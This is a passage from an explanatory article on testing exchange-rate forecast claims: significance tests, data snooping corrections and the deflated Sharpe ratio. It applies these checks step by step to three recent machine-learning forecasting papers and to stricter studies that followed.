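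Testing on data published after the model's release also rules out memory, as long as the model cannot search the web and has not been updated. Mombaerts, Taws and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution*, did this for daily currency rates, using a language model with a cutoff of December 2023 and only later test periods. But there is little new data at first. After twelve months, a forecaster with a true monthly hit rate of 58.3% would average about seven correct calls, and a coin toss six.

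A third check is to reverse the sign of each daily return on the toss of a coin, build an artificial exchange rate from the results, and rerun the whole study on it with nothing else changed. The moves are the same size, but their direction is now unpredictable, so a study that uses no future information should have an average hit rate of 50% over many repetitions. With the centred three-day average, the hit rate would still be about 70%.

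The coin tosses have to come before any other processing. If a study uses monthly averages, randomising the daily returns still produces the false 58% hit rate, which exposes the problem. Randomising the monthly changes instead would destroy the pattern and hide the problem. Randomising signs also can't detect the use of revised economic figures or a language model's memory, because both relate to what really happened, not to the artificial history.

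## Testing a hit rate against chance and against the number of attempts

Even with clean data and a fair benchmark, the 70 correct months out of 120 in the invented claim could be luck. How likely that is depends on the score, on how often the market rose and how often the network predicted a rise, and on how many networks the researchers tried.

### Seventy heads in 120 tosses

If rises and falls are equally likely, a forecaster without skill is like someone guessing coin tosses. The number of correct calls in n tosses averages n ÷ 2, with a standard deviation of √n ÷ 2. For 120 months, the average is 60 and the standard deviation is about 5.5, so 70 correct calls is 1.8 standard deviations above the average. The exact binomial probability of 70 or more correct calls is 4.1%.

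Most researchers would call that probability significant because it is below the customary 5%, but it is one-sided. If the researchers would also have written a paper about a network that was wrong in 70 months, as a signal to do the opposite, the other tail counts too and the probability is about 8%. The 95% interval for the network's true hit rate is also wide, running from about 49.5% to 67%.

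A coin toss is the wrong comparison if the way the data are compiled creates a pattern, as monthly averaging does, or if the exchange rate rose much more often than it fell.

### The Pesaran-Timmermann test

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, dealt with a market and a forecaster that both favour one direction. Their test compares the hit rate with what the forecaster would get on average by saying "up" just as often, but at random times. Let U be the share of months in which the price rose and F the share in which the forecast was "up". If the two are unrelated, the expected hit rate is

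P* = U × F + (1 − U) × (1 − F)

With P as the actual hit rate and n as the number of months, the test statistic is

S = (P − P*) ÷ √(V − V*)

V = P* × (1 − P*) ÷ n

V* = [(2U − 1)² × F(1 − F) + (2F − 1)² × U(1 − U)] ÷ n + 4UF(1 − U)(1 − F) ÷ n²

V is the variance of the hit rate when there is no skill, and V* corrects for U and F coming from the same 120 months. Without skill, S roughly follows the standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

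The invented paper gives only the total of 70. Here are four records that would produce it.

| Months the US dollar rose | Months the network said "up" | "Up" calls right | "Down" calls right | Expected hits without skill | S | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 35 of 60 | 35 of 60 | 60.0 | 1.83 | 3.3% |
| 70 | 80 | 50 of 80 | 20 of 40 | 63.3 | 1.31 | 9.4% |
| 70 | 100 | 60 of 100 | 10 of 20 | 66.7 | 0.83 | 20% |
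| 70 | 120 | 70 of 120 | none made | 70.0 | undefined | none |

The p-value is the probability that a forecaster without skill does at least this well. In the first row it is a little below the exact 4.1% because the normal distribution is an approximation. In the last row the network always predicts "up", so S is zero divided by zero. Real Statistics' *Pesaran-Timmermann Test*, a guide to running the test in a spreadsheet, warns that this happens whenever all the forecasts or all the outcomes have the same sign.

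A paper should therefore report the share of "up" calls as well as the share of rises. A reader can then combine those two shares with the hit rate and n to do the test by hand.

### How much data an edge needs

A test can also miss real skill. Its power is the probability that it detects skill of a given size. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of independent forecasts needed is about

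n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

where p is the true hit rate. The last column of the table shows how often a forecaster with that true hit rate would score 70 or more out of 120.

| True hit rate | Forecasts needed | Years of daily forecasts | Years of monthly forecasts | Chance of 70 or more out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 15,500 | 61 | 1,290 | 6% |
| 52% | 3,900 | 15 | 320 | 10% |
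| 55% | 620 | 2.4 | 51 | 26% |
| 58.3% | 220 | 0.9 | 18 | 54% |
| 60% | 150 | 0.6 | 13 | 68% |

The best trend rules for major currencies implied a daily hit rate of 52% to 53%. Confirming that a 52% hit rate is better than chance takes about 15 years of daily forecasts, and other traders may well have found the same edge by then. With monthly forecasts, it would take more than three centuries.

Ten years of monthly data can therefore confirm only implausibly large edges. This also distorts the published results. If the true hit rate is 52% and researchers write up only significant results, every published figure from a ten-year monthly test will be 58.3% or higher. The published edge over a coin toss will be at least four times the real one.

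### Comparing errors: Diebold-Mariano

The test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995 can compare two forecasts by any measure of loss, such as squared error, not only by direction. For each period, the researcher subtracts the model's loss from the benchmark's. The statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic, where "robust" means the standard error allows for differences that vary in size or are related from one period to the next.

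The made-up five-month model called four directions out of five. The no-change forecast's loss minus the model's, in squared percentage points, was 0.05, −0.05, 0.15, 0.05 and −2.25. The average is −0.41 and its standard error is 0.46, so the statistic is −0.9. The model did worse than the no-change forecast, but five months are too few to show that the difference was more than bad luck.

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold complained that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, not models. For example, it can be used to check whether one bank's published forecasts were significantly better than another's. Researchers mostly use it on models that they fit themselves and then run over past data as if in real time. Diebold argued that this is a poor way to choose between models, and that simpler comparisons using the full sample are more convincing. But checking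 whether a model would have forecast well requires an out-of-sample test, and the benchmark creates a difficulty there.

### Why the random walk needs the Clark-West test

Economists say that the random walk is nested in most exchange-rate models, because they forecast no change when every coefficient is zero. Write r for the return and g for the model's forecast of it. The no-change forecast has a squared error of r², and the model's is (r − g)², so the difference is

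r² − (r − g)² = 2rg − g²

If returns are unpredictable, the product of the return r and the forecast g averages zero, but g² is always positive, so the forecast adds g² to the average squared error. A model whose coefficients should all be zero will therefore tend to lose to the no-change forecast, because estimation never gives exactly zero. For example, estimating an intercept and one coefficient on 120 months of a currency with a monthly standard deviation of 2.3% produces forecasts of about 0.3% from noise alone. The expected out-of-sample R² is then about −1.7%.

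Clark and West (2005), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference*, pointed this out for the no-change benchmark. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, extended the correction to other benchmarks. For each period, they add back the squared gap between the two forecasts:

adjusted difference = benchmark's squared error − [model's squared error − (benchmark's forecast − model's forecast)²]

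The researcher averages this over the test period and divides the average by its standard error, as in the Diebold-Mariano test. A result above 1.645 is significant at roughly the 5% level.

Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations in which the larger model had no advantage, so a test at the 10% level should wrongly find one about 10% of the time. The uncorrected test typically did so less than 1% of the time, so it would also miss a lot of real predictability. The corrected test did so about 8% of the time. The theory behind the corrected test covers linear models fitted by least squares, and Clark and West warn that some of their results may not carry over to non-linear models, which would include neural networks.

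When the benchmark is the no-change forecast, the adjusted difference is 2rg. The average of rg is the profit, before costs, of a trader who bets in proportion to each forecast. So a Clark-West test against this benchmark tests whether that trader made more money than luck would explain. As Rogoff objected, a model can pass the test with larger errors than the no-change forecast. This happens when its forecasts tend to point in the right direction but are too large.

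### Forecasts that are not independent

All these calculations are wrong if they count related forecasts as independent. Suppose the invented network had forecast the direction over the next three months, once a month for ten years. Each outcome would share two months of returns with the next. If the exchange rate is a random walk and the network rarely changes its call, its 120 results carry about as much information as 51 independent ones. The chance of getting 70 or more calls right without skill then rises from 4% to about 13%.

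The usual remedy is to estimate how strongly neighbouring results are related and widen the standard error to match. This works poorly when the forecast horizon is long and the data are short. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the variance estimated for the Diebold-Mariano test is often negative in these cases. A true variance cannot be negative, so the test gives no usable result.

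Slow-moving predictors can also bias tests of direction. Researchers often run these tests with a logit regression, which relates the probability of a rise to a predictor such as the dividend-price ratio. This ratio changes slowly and falls whenever the share price jumps, so its unexpected changes are closely correlated with the returns it is supposed to predict. Lindenau and Demetrescu (2025), in *(When) Do persistent predictors predict stock returns directionally?*, simulated 1,000 periods of unpredictable returns with predictors of this kind. The usual t-statistic should have centred on zero but was shifted away. The shift grew with the predictor's persistence and with its correlation with returns, and it vanished when that correlation was zero.

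They then ran the ordinary logit test in rolling windows on unpredictable data. At a nominal 5% level, the test wrongly detected predictability in 15% to 55% of the simulations with highly persistent predictors and strong correlation. A significant logit coefficient on such a predictor could easily be a false positive.

Their own test replaces the logit with a linear regression of the direction (1 for a rise, 0 for a fall) on the predictor. To measure the relationship, it uses two variables in place of the predictor's raw level, a version of the predictor in which the effect of old changes gradually fades and a smooth function of time. They run the regression in every window, keep the largest statistic, and compare it with the largest statistic from artificial data in which direction is unpredictable. This comparison also allows for the number of windows. In most simulations the false-alarm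 rate was close to or below 5%.

In the test on the monthly direction of the S&P 500, the dividend yield, the gap between long and short interest rates and a few other variables had predictive power only in limited periods, mostly between 1940 and 1980. Inflation was a significant predictor from 1980 to 2010. For daily returns on 25 large American companies, the periods with significant results showed no clear pattern over time.

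Currency forecasters face the same danger when the predictor contains the exchange rate itself, and Engel and Wu's simulations of random walks show that the Clark-West correction does not protect against it.

### Counting the attempts

The 4% probability applies to a researcher who built one network and tested it once. Somebody who tries five lengths of input history with four network sizes has twenty networks. If none has any skill and their calls are independent, the best of the twenty is expected to score 58.5%, slightly more than the invented claim. The chance that at least one gets 70 or more correct is

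1 − (1 − 0.041)²⁰ = 57%

| Networks tried | Expected best hit rate | Chance that at least one gets 70 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 4% |
| 5 | 55.3% | 19% |
| 20 | 58.5% | 57% |
| 100 | 61.4% | 98% |

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares such searches to a newsletter swindle. The swindler tells half of a large mailing list that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only those who received the correct prediction. After several months, a sizeable group has seen only correct forecasts and may pay for the next one.

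The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, multiplies the p-value by the number of attempts. With twenty networks, a p-value of 4.1% becomes 82%. To be significant at the 5% level after this correction, the best network would need 76 correct months, a hit rate of 63.3%.

Multiplying the p-value by the number of attempts is too strict when the attempts are similar. Two networks that differ only slightly in size will make mostly the same predictions, so trying the second adds little extra chance of a lucky score. The econometrician Halbert White devised a test, the reality check, that takes this similarity into account.

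### The reality check, step by step

Suppose the researchers kept the monthly forecasts of all twenty networks and of a benchmark, such as a rule that predicts whichever direction has been more common so far.

1. For each network and each month, score a correct call as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and subtract the benchmark's score. Average the differences over the 120 months to get each network's lead over the benchmark.
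2. Find the largest lead. With the claimed network at 58.3% and a benchmark at 50%, it is 8.3 percentage points.
3. Build an artificial history of 120 months by drawing months at random from the real ones, with repeats. Draw them in short runs of consecutive months, so that any relationship between neighbouring months survives. Use the same months for every network, so that networks that resemble each other still do.
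4. Recalculate each network's lead in the artificial history, subtract its real lead, and record the largest result. Subtracting the real lead removes any true skill, so what remains is the luck of the best network in a search like this one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the largest result is at least as big as the real largest lead.

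White tried this on daily returns of the S&P 500. He built a regression from every possible set of three out of 29 indicators of the kind traders calculate from past prices, 3,654 models in all. He compared their forecasts for 758 days from June 1991 to May 1994 with a benchmark forecast based on the average past return. The best model called the direction correctly on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for the benchmark, a difference of 30 days.

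The best model had a p-value of 0.36% when treated as the only one tried, and 20.4% under the reality check, which accounted for all 3,654 models. A Bonferroni correction would have been useless, because 0.36% times 3,654 is far above 100%. About 60 independent attempts would have raised the p-value to 20.4%, so the 3,654 models were mostly variations on each other.

A different model was best by squared error, with a p-value of 10.7% when tested on its own and 36.7% after the reality check.

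The reality check requires the forecasts of every model, including the ones the researchers abandoned, but a reader usually has only the best-performing model's. The reader can at best count the choices the paper mentions (input lengths, network sizes, currencies, horizons, test periods) and treat the total as a rough guide to the number of attempts, since the models may overlap and the paper may not mention every attempt.

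### Hansen's test and the deflated Sharpe ratio

Adding poor models to the search can weaken White's test. Step 4 treats every model as if it were as good as the benchmark, so a poor model with erratic results can produce the largest lead in many artificial histories and raise the p-value of a good one. In 2005 Peter Hansen proposed a test of superior predictive ability that divides each lead by its standard error, so that erratic models no longer dominate. It also stops treating clearly inferior models as equal to the benchmark. For 120 months, a model counts as clearly inferior if it trails the benchmark by more than about 1.8 standard errors.

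Hsu and colleagues used a refinement of this approach in their search over currency trading rules. Even Hansen's version can miss real skill. Song (2013) tested White's 3,654 models on data from March 2003 to July 2008, using a new test that combines two approaches, and got much lower p-values than White's or Hansen's test gave. So failing these tests is weaker evidence against a model than passing them is evidence for it.

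For trading strategies, Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct the Sharpe ratio for the number of attempts and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. They first work out the ratio that the best of N unskilled strategies would be expected to show:

SR₀ = d × [0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))]

Here d is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the attempts, and z(x) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability x. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

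DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²)]

where SR is the observed ratio per period and T is the number of periods. Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are, and is 3 for a normal distribution. The result lies between 0 and 1, and analysts usually look for at least 0.95. If SR is positive and above SR₀, negative skewness lowers the result, so a carry trade that earns small gains between crashes gets less credit for a good record.

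The invented claim's hit rate implies a monthly Sharpe ratio of about 0.133 if the network is equally accurate on large and small moves. With one attempt and normally distributed returns, the deflated ratio is 0.93, just below the usual threshold. With twenty independent attempts, SR₀ is about 0.173, which is higher than the network's Sharpe ratio, and the deflated ratio falls to 0.33.

### From a p-value to a probability of skill

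The chance that a network is skilled depends on both its p-value and how common skilled networks are among those that researchers test, and Bayes' rule combines the two. A p-value of 4% therefore doesn't mean that the network has a 96% chance of being skilled.

The rule needs inputs that nobody knows, so the following figures are assumptions. Suppose that 5% of claims like this one describe real skill, that a skilled network passes the test 60% of the time, and that an unskilled one passes 4% of the time. Of 1,000 claims, 50 are real and 30 of those pass. The other 950 have nothing behind them, but 38 pass by luck. The chance that a claim which passes is real is

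30 ÷ (30 + 38) = 44%

The 60% pass rate assumes that a skilled network has a true hit rate of about 59%, far above what the record of currency forecasting suggests. If skill means a hit rate of 52%, such a network passes only about 10% of the time, and the chance that a passing claim is real drops to 11%.

Suppose that each group of researchers tried twenty independent networks and reported the best. An unskilled group then passes 57% of the time, so about 540 of the 950 empty claims pass. Even if all 50 real claims pass too, only 8% of the passing claims are real.

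The table shows how much the answer depends on the first assumption. The middle column keeps the 60% pass rate for skilled networks, and the last column uses 100%.

| Share of claims that are real (assumed) | Chance of real skill after a pass, one attempt | Chance of real skill after a pass, twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 2% |
| 5% | 44% | 8% |
| 20% | 79% | 30% |

Someone who believes that one claim in five is real would still doubt that the best of twenty networks has real skill. Testing on new data can settle the question much faster than arguing about the starting figure. If the network with a 44% chance of real skill passed the same test, unchanged, on another ten years of data, that chance would rise to 92%.

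## Three published forecasting claims, checked step by step

This section checks three recent papers on exchange rates, each in the same order by target, benchmark, leakage, sample size, number of attempts and trading costs. Some of the faults are visible in the papers' own tables. Other possible faults can't be confirmed or ruled out because the researchers left out a necessary detail.

### EXFormer

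In *EXFormer*, Liu, Ślepaczuk and Tang (2025) present a Transformer that forecasts the next day's return for the euro, the yen and the pound against the US dollar. Its inputs are the past 5 to 30 trading days of 28 series, including other exchange rates, share indices, bond yields, commodity prices and American economic data. The model gives each series a weight that changes daily. They write that it "consistently outperforms the random walk and other baselines". The data run from May 2010 to August 2024, and the test period is the last 10%, about 360 trading days from spring 2023.

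Returns are the right thing to forecast, but the returns used here appear to have the wrong sign. The largest one-day return listed for the pound is +9.3%, although the pound's largest move in those years was its fall after the Brexit vote in June 2016. Buying and holding "USD/JPY" loses 8% over a test period in which the dollar rose from about 131 to 145 yen. If every sign is reversed, hit rates and profits stay the same, so this is probably harmless.

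The benchmark is a bigger problem. In their trading test, Liu and colleagues use "random walk" to mean a forecast that yesterday's return will repeat, and their error figures suggest that they used the same forecast in the error comparison. If returns are unpredictable and have variance σ², that forecast has an expected squared error of 2σ². A model that always forecasts zero has an expected squared error of σ², which is 50% lower. On the euro, all ten models in the comparison beat this random walk with every length of input history.

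Liu and colleagues give no out-of-sample R², but their tables allow an estimate. Some of the rival networks had the same trading results as buying and holding, or the mirror image, so they must have predicted the same direction every day. Their squared errors were about half the benchmark's, which is what forecasts close to zero would produce. The table compares EXFormer with these networks using 15 days of input history, the length Liu and colleagues prefer. The implied Sharpe ratios come from the hit rates and the formulas given earlier. The low end assumes equal skill on all moves, and the high end assumes a constant shift in the mean.

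| | Euro | Yen | Pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXFormer's hit rate | 55.6% | 59.8% | 55.0% |
| Hit rate of the better constant call | 50.3% | 58.7% | 53.6% |
| Estimated out-of-sample R² | −48% | +1% | +0.7% |
| Implied Sharpe ratio | 1.4–2.2 | 2.5–3.9 | 1.3–2.0 |
| Reported Sharpe ratio, before costs | 2.09 | 1.89 | 1.90 |
| Reported Sharpe ratio, after costs | 0.92 | 1.51 | 1.00 |

The abstract's largest improvement in directional accuracy, 22.8%, is for the yen. This is a relative improvement, from 48.7% for the repeat-yesterday rule to 59.8% for EXFormer. Somebody who predicted every day that the dollar would rise against the yen would have been right 58.7% of the time, or on about four fewer days than EXFormer.

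The euro's negative R² may only mean that the forecasts were too large. The reported Sharpe ratios for the euro and the pound also fit the hit rates. For the yen, the reported ratio is lower than the hit rate implies because the dollar rose a little on many days and fell by more on fewer days. Always holding dollars against yen earned about 7.6%, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.63. EXFormer earned 25.8% on the yen, so it must have done better on large moves. Correcting a wrong call on a 1% move adds 2 percentage points to the return, so about eight such days could account for the difference.

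Liu and colleagues took some care over leakage, splitting the data by date and scaling the inputs using only the training data. But they carried monthly economic figures forward to fill the daily gaps without saying whether each figure enters on its publication date or at the start of the month it describes. They also don't give the hour at which their exchange rates were recorded. If it was earlier than the close of the American share and bond markets, the inputs would include part of the return being forecast. The inputs clearly matter, because without the daily weights the hit rates fall below 50%. But most of the rival networks scored close to 50%, and if they had the same inputs, a large leak should have helped them too.

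The test has about 360 forecasts, too few for skill of this size, because reliably detecting a true hit rate of 55% takes about 620. In the paper's own test against the repeat-yesterday rule, the 15-day improvement is significant at the 5% level only for the yen. The paper also doesn't report how often the network predicted a rise, so a reader can't run the Pesaran-Timmermann test.

The choice of 15 days is the clearest fault. They chose it after comparing trading results on the test data, and the other lengths did far worse:

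| Days of input history | Euro | Yen | Pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 15 | 2.09 | 1.89 | 1.90 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

These are Sharpe ratios before costs. The average over the other four lengths is between 0.5 and 0.6 for each currency. The repeat-yesterday rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.09 on the yen, higher than EXFormer's at every length except 15 days.

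Luck is not a complete explanation. If the three currencies were independent, the same length of history would be best for all of them by chance only once in 25 times. But all three are rates against the dollar, so they are not independent, and it is odd that adding five days of history removes half to three-quarters of the Sharpe ratio. If we count only these five attempts and assume normally distributed returns, the deflated Sharpe ratios are about 0.93 for the euro and 0.91 for the yen and the pound, just below the usual threshold of 0.95. Any other design choices made after seeing test results would lower them further.

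Unlike many such papers, this one includes trading costs, at 7 basis points for each change of position. That is well above the 0.9 to 2.6 basis points that Melvin and colleagues measured for a round trip in the euro. The text then gives after-cost Sharpe ratios of 1.42, 2.02 and 1.88, but these come from the column for the Sortino ratio, a similar measure that counts only downside variation. The actual Sharpe ratios are in the last row of the first table. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over 1.4 years has a standard error of about 0.84, so the results for the euro and the pound are little more than one standard error above zero.

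The paper reports costs only for the 15-day version. On the euro, they reduced that version's average return by about 0.028% a day. None of the other four versions earned more than 0.018% a day before costs, so all four would have lost money if they had traded as often. The profits also leave out interest, which would have raised returns on days when the strategy held dollars against yen and lowered them on days when it held yen against dollars.

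### Neural ARFIMA

Besher, Panja and colleagues (2025), in *Neural ARFIMA model for forecasting BRIC exchange rates with long memory*, forecast the Brazilian real, the Russian rouble, the Indian rupee and the Chinese yuan against the US dollar. They fit each exchange rate with an ARFIMA model, which describes a series in which the effects of a shock fade slowly. They then feed that model's errors, past exchange rates and several economic variables into a neural network with at most five hidden units. They write in the abstract that the combined model "consistently outperforms a broad range of forecasting benchmarks across multiple horizons".

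Besher and colleagues forecast the exchange rate's average level in each month, which makes percentage errors look small, but their 16 benchmarks include the no-change forecast. Their model had a lower root mean squared error than that forecast in 23 of 24 combinations of currency and horizon. The exception was the rupee at 12 months, where the model's error was 1.16 and the no-change forecast's was 0.47. At four years, the model's errors were 29% to 62% smaller than those of the no-change forecast. In the studies that Jackson and Magkonis collected, the average model's errors were 4% larger.

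They test six horizons, from one month to four years, but make only one set of forecasts for each, all ending in October 2023. The one-month test therefore has only one observation per currency. The table shows the results for that month in units of each currency per dollar. The average monthly move comes from their scaled error figures for the four test years.

| Currency | Average monthly move | No-change error | Neural ARFIMA error | Model's error as share of average move |
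|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.159 | 0.117 | 0.002 | 1.3% |
| Rouble | 3.47 | 4.171 | 0.040 | 1.2% |
| Rupee | 0.69 | 0.146 | 0.005 | 0.7% |
| Yuan | 0.065 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.6% |

These errors are too small to be a sign of skill. October's average rate depends on October's news, which nobody knew in September, so even an excellent model should miss by a substantial part of a typical move. Luck is also implausible, because a forecast without special information would land this close less than once in 50 times for any one currency, and less than once in six million times for all four if they are independent. Monthly averaging can't explain the errors either. Even a forecaster with daily data could cut the root mean squared error by only about 27%, and these errors are 96% to 99% smaller than the no-change forecast's.

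One possible explanation is how the researchers chose the network's settings. They tried up to five past exchange rates, five past errors and five hidden units, with and without a direct link from inputs to output, 250 combinations in all. They kept the one with the smallest error on a validation set, but they don't give the validation set's dates. If it included the test month, we would expect very small errors. With 250 forecasts scattered around the outcome as widely as the rate typically moves, the closest would miss by about 0.6% of an average move. The table's figures run from 0.6% to 1.3%. This doesn't prove that the test month influenced the choice, but that is the first thing to check, and the researchers have published their code and data.

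The same check could also show where the model gets future values of its economic variables, such as oil price growth and the gap between interest rates, which it needs to forecast several months ahead. Besher and colleagues explain that each forecast of the exchange rate feeds into the next, but don't say where the later values of the other variables come from. If they are the actual values, the long-horizon results are not forecasts, for the same reason that Meese and Rogoff's were not. *Package {narfima}* (Chakraborty, Besher and colleagues, 2025) describes an R package that lets the user supply the economic variables, so the software alone doesn't show which values were used.

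The evidence for long memory, the reason for using an ARFIMA model, is also weak. The parameter *d* controls how slowly shocks fade. It is 1 for a random walk, where they never fade, but this method only allows values between 0 and 0.5. All 24 estimates fall between 0.489 and 0.499. Estimates so close to the upper limit suggest that the true value is higher, and a random walk would probably produce the same pattern.

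Their significance tests gave mixed results. In a test that ranks models across all 24 combinations, the no-change forecast was not significantly worse than the new model by root mean squared error. That test treats the 24 combinations as separate, but the four-year test period contains all the shorter ones. Another test, based on squared errors, rejected the no-change forecast at the 5% level for each of the four currencies. They report no hit rates, trading results or costs.

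### The Canadian dollar study of 2026

*Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, published in June 2026, forecasts the same exchange rate as the invented claim. It tests linear regression and four tree-based methods, which combine many simple decision rules, against the no-change forecast and a standard smoothing method. According to the abstract, linear regression is "the only model that statistically outperforms naïve random walk model".

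The target is again the level of the monthly average, calculated from the Bank of Canada's daily rates. The data end on 1 May 2026, so the last of the 113 monthly averages covers a single day. If the daily rate is a random walk, the change from April's average to the 1 May rate is typically 27% smaller than the change between two full monthly averages. A forecast equal to the 30 April rate would have been off by only one day's move. This one unusual month matters because there are only 18 test months.

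The researchers describe every model as highly accurate because its average percentage error is below 10%, a threshold they take from a study of diesel engines. The no-change forecast also meets this threshold, with an error of 0.92%, so meeting it means little here. The table gives the models' errors and the out-of-sample R² calculated from them.

| Model | Root mean squared error | Average percentage error | Out-of-sample R² |
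|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0158 | 0.92% | 0% |
| Linear regression | 0.0197 | 1.25% | −55% |
| Random forest | 0.0202 | 1.17% | −63% |
| AdaBoost | 0.0225 | 1.36% | −103% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.0228 | 1.28% | −108% |
| XGBoost | 0.0235 | 1.39% | −121% |
| Smoothing method | 0.0308 | 1.86% | −280% |

Linear regression did worse than the no-change forecast on both measures, so its reported win cannot be real if this table is right. The win is based on a Diebold-Mariano statistic of +3.06. The researchers define a positive value to mean that the model had the smaller squared errors, but linear regression had larger ones, so the statistic must be negative. If only its sign is wrong, linear regression was significantly worse than the no-change forecast. The statistics for all the other models are negative, as they should be.

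Monthly averaging should have made this benchmark easier to beat. Models that use only past monthly averages, as these do, can in theory have a root mean squared error up to about 3% lower than the benchmark's, but none of these achieved that. The paper's diagnostic test implies a correlation between successive monthly changes of only about 0.09 in size, compared with 0.25 in theory, so there may have been little for the models to find in this sample. The researchers had the daily rates and could have used the last one of each month as the benchmark. If the rate follows a random walk, that benchmark's expected error would be about 0.0115, which would make the models look even worse.

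The researchers kept future information out of the inputs and refit each model before each forecast. But they start with only 83 usable months to fit 15 inputs, two of which are exact combinations of others. Estimating that many coefficients adds noise, even if the model is correct. Tree-based methods have another problem. A random forest averages past outcomes, so it cannot forecast a rate above the highest in its training data, and the Canadian dollar was at its weakest of the whole sample during the test period.

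The number of attempts matters less here because none of the models beat the no-change forecast. The researchers acknowledge that 18 months is too short for firm conclusions. They report no hit rates or trading results, and warn against treating their forecasts as a reliable trading rule. Apart from the claim about linear regression, the study's findings match most earlier research, in which the no-change forecast also did best.

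The table sets the three papers against the six checks.

| Check | EXFormer | Neural ARFIMA | Canadian dollar study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Daily returns, apparently with signs reversed | Level of monthly averages | Level of monthly averages; last month is one day |
| Benchmark | Fault shown: repeats yesterday's return, which is easy to beat | No-change forecast, but from the last monthly average | No-change forecast, but from the last monthly average; every model lost to it |
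| Leakage | Open: recording hours and publication dates | Open: validation dates and future economic variables | No leak apparent; inputs use past months only |
| Sample size | About 360 days | Fault shown: one starting date per horizon, one month in the shortest test | Fault shown: 18 months |
| Attempts | Fault shown: input length chosen on test results | 250 settings per test; open whether test data influenced the choice | Six models, none better than no change |
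| Costs | Included, but only for the best input length; Sharpe ratios misquoted | Not tested | Not tested |

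## What strict tests of machine-learning forecasts have found

Other recent studies compare machine-learning models with a proper benchmark and take more care over leakage and the number of attempts. Most find little or nothing for exchange rates. The main exception is a study of monthly rates, whose forecasting success depends on measures of market stress.

### Economic data and market stress

Filippou, Rapach and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Fundamentals and Short-Run Exchange Rate Prediction*, forecast monthly changes in ten currencies against the US dollar from January 1995 to September 2020. They used end-of-month rates, so averaging rates over the month can't have created any predictability. Each month they re-estimated their models on all earlier data, starting with the ten years from 1985.

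Ten of their predictors compare each country with the United States or describe its currency, such as differences in inflation, unemployment, interest rates and dividend yields. Six others describe the world as a whole, including the volatility of the currency market and an index of geopolitical risk. They multiplied each of the ten by each of the six, which gives 60 more predictors and 70 in total. These products let the effect of an economic variable change with market conditions. For interest rates and volatility, for example, the model is

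expected rise in the US dollar = (a + b × volatility) × (foreign interest rate − US interest rate)

The estimate of *b* is positive, so high-interest currencies are more likely to fall when volatility jumps. This fits the carry trade's losses in crises.

With 70 predictors and noisy data, an ordinary regression fits the noise. Filippou and colleagues instead used an elastic net, a regression that shrinks coefficients and sets many of them to zero. They also trained a small neural network with four hidden layers and averaged the two forecasts. The table shows the out-of-sample R² relative to the no-change forecast.

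| Model | All ten currencies | Canadian dollar | Pound | Yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, 70 predictors | −8.74% | −19.75% | −14.13% | −12.36% |
| Elastic net, 10 country predictors only | −0.29% | −3.10% | +0.28% | −2.01% |
| Elastic net, 70 predictors | +1.51% | 0.00% | +3.24% | −0.38% |
| Neural network, 70 predictors | +1.74% | +0.91% | +3.03% | +0.28% |
| Average of elastic net and network | +1.86% | +0.87% | +3.41% | +0.19% |

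Without the products, the elastic net did worse than the no-change forecast, and without the penalty the regression did much worse. The neural network's R² was only about 0.2 percentage points higher than the elastic net's.

By the Clark-West test, the averaged forecast beat the no-change forecast for all of the ten currencies except the Canadian dollar and the yen. An R² of 0.87% corresponds to a hit rate of about 53% to 56%, depending on whether the forecaster does better on large moves. So the best published result of this kind is below the invented claim's 58.3% for the same currency pair, and even the published result could be luck.

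The gains were largest when markets were turbulent, and many of the five-year periods that include late 2008 have an R² above 6%. The method worked less well when Filippou and colleagues measured currencies against the yen, and much less well against the Swiss franc. It therefore seems to predict mainly the US dollar, in which case its successes with the ten currencies are far from independent.

They then simulated an investor who used the forecasts to divide money among the currencies each month. The comparison portfolio used the no-change forecast, so it relied on interest rates alone and was in effect a well-managed carry trade. These are the annual Sharpe ratios:

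| Portfolio | Whole period | To August 2008 | From September 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 1.11 | 0.49 |
| Average of the two | 0.87 | 1.07 | 0.68 |
| No-change forecast | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.15 |
| Conventional carry trade | 0.33 | 0.77 | −0.08 |

The forecasts hardly improved the Sharpe ratio until the crisis, and almost all of their advantage came after the carry trade stopped making money. The ratios use prices midway between buying and selling quotes, so they leave out trading costs, but Filippou and colleagues report that the results held in further checks, including one that accounted for these costs.

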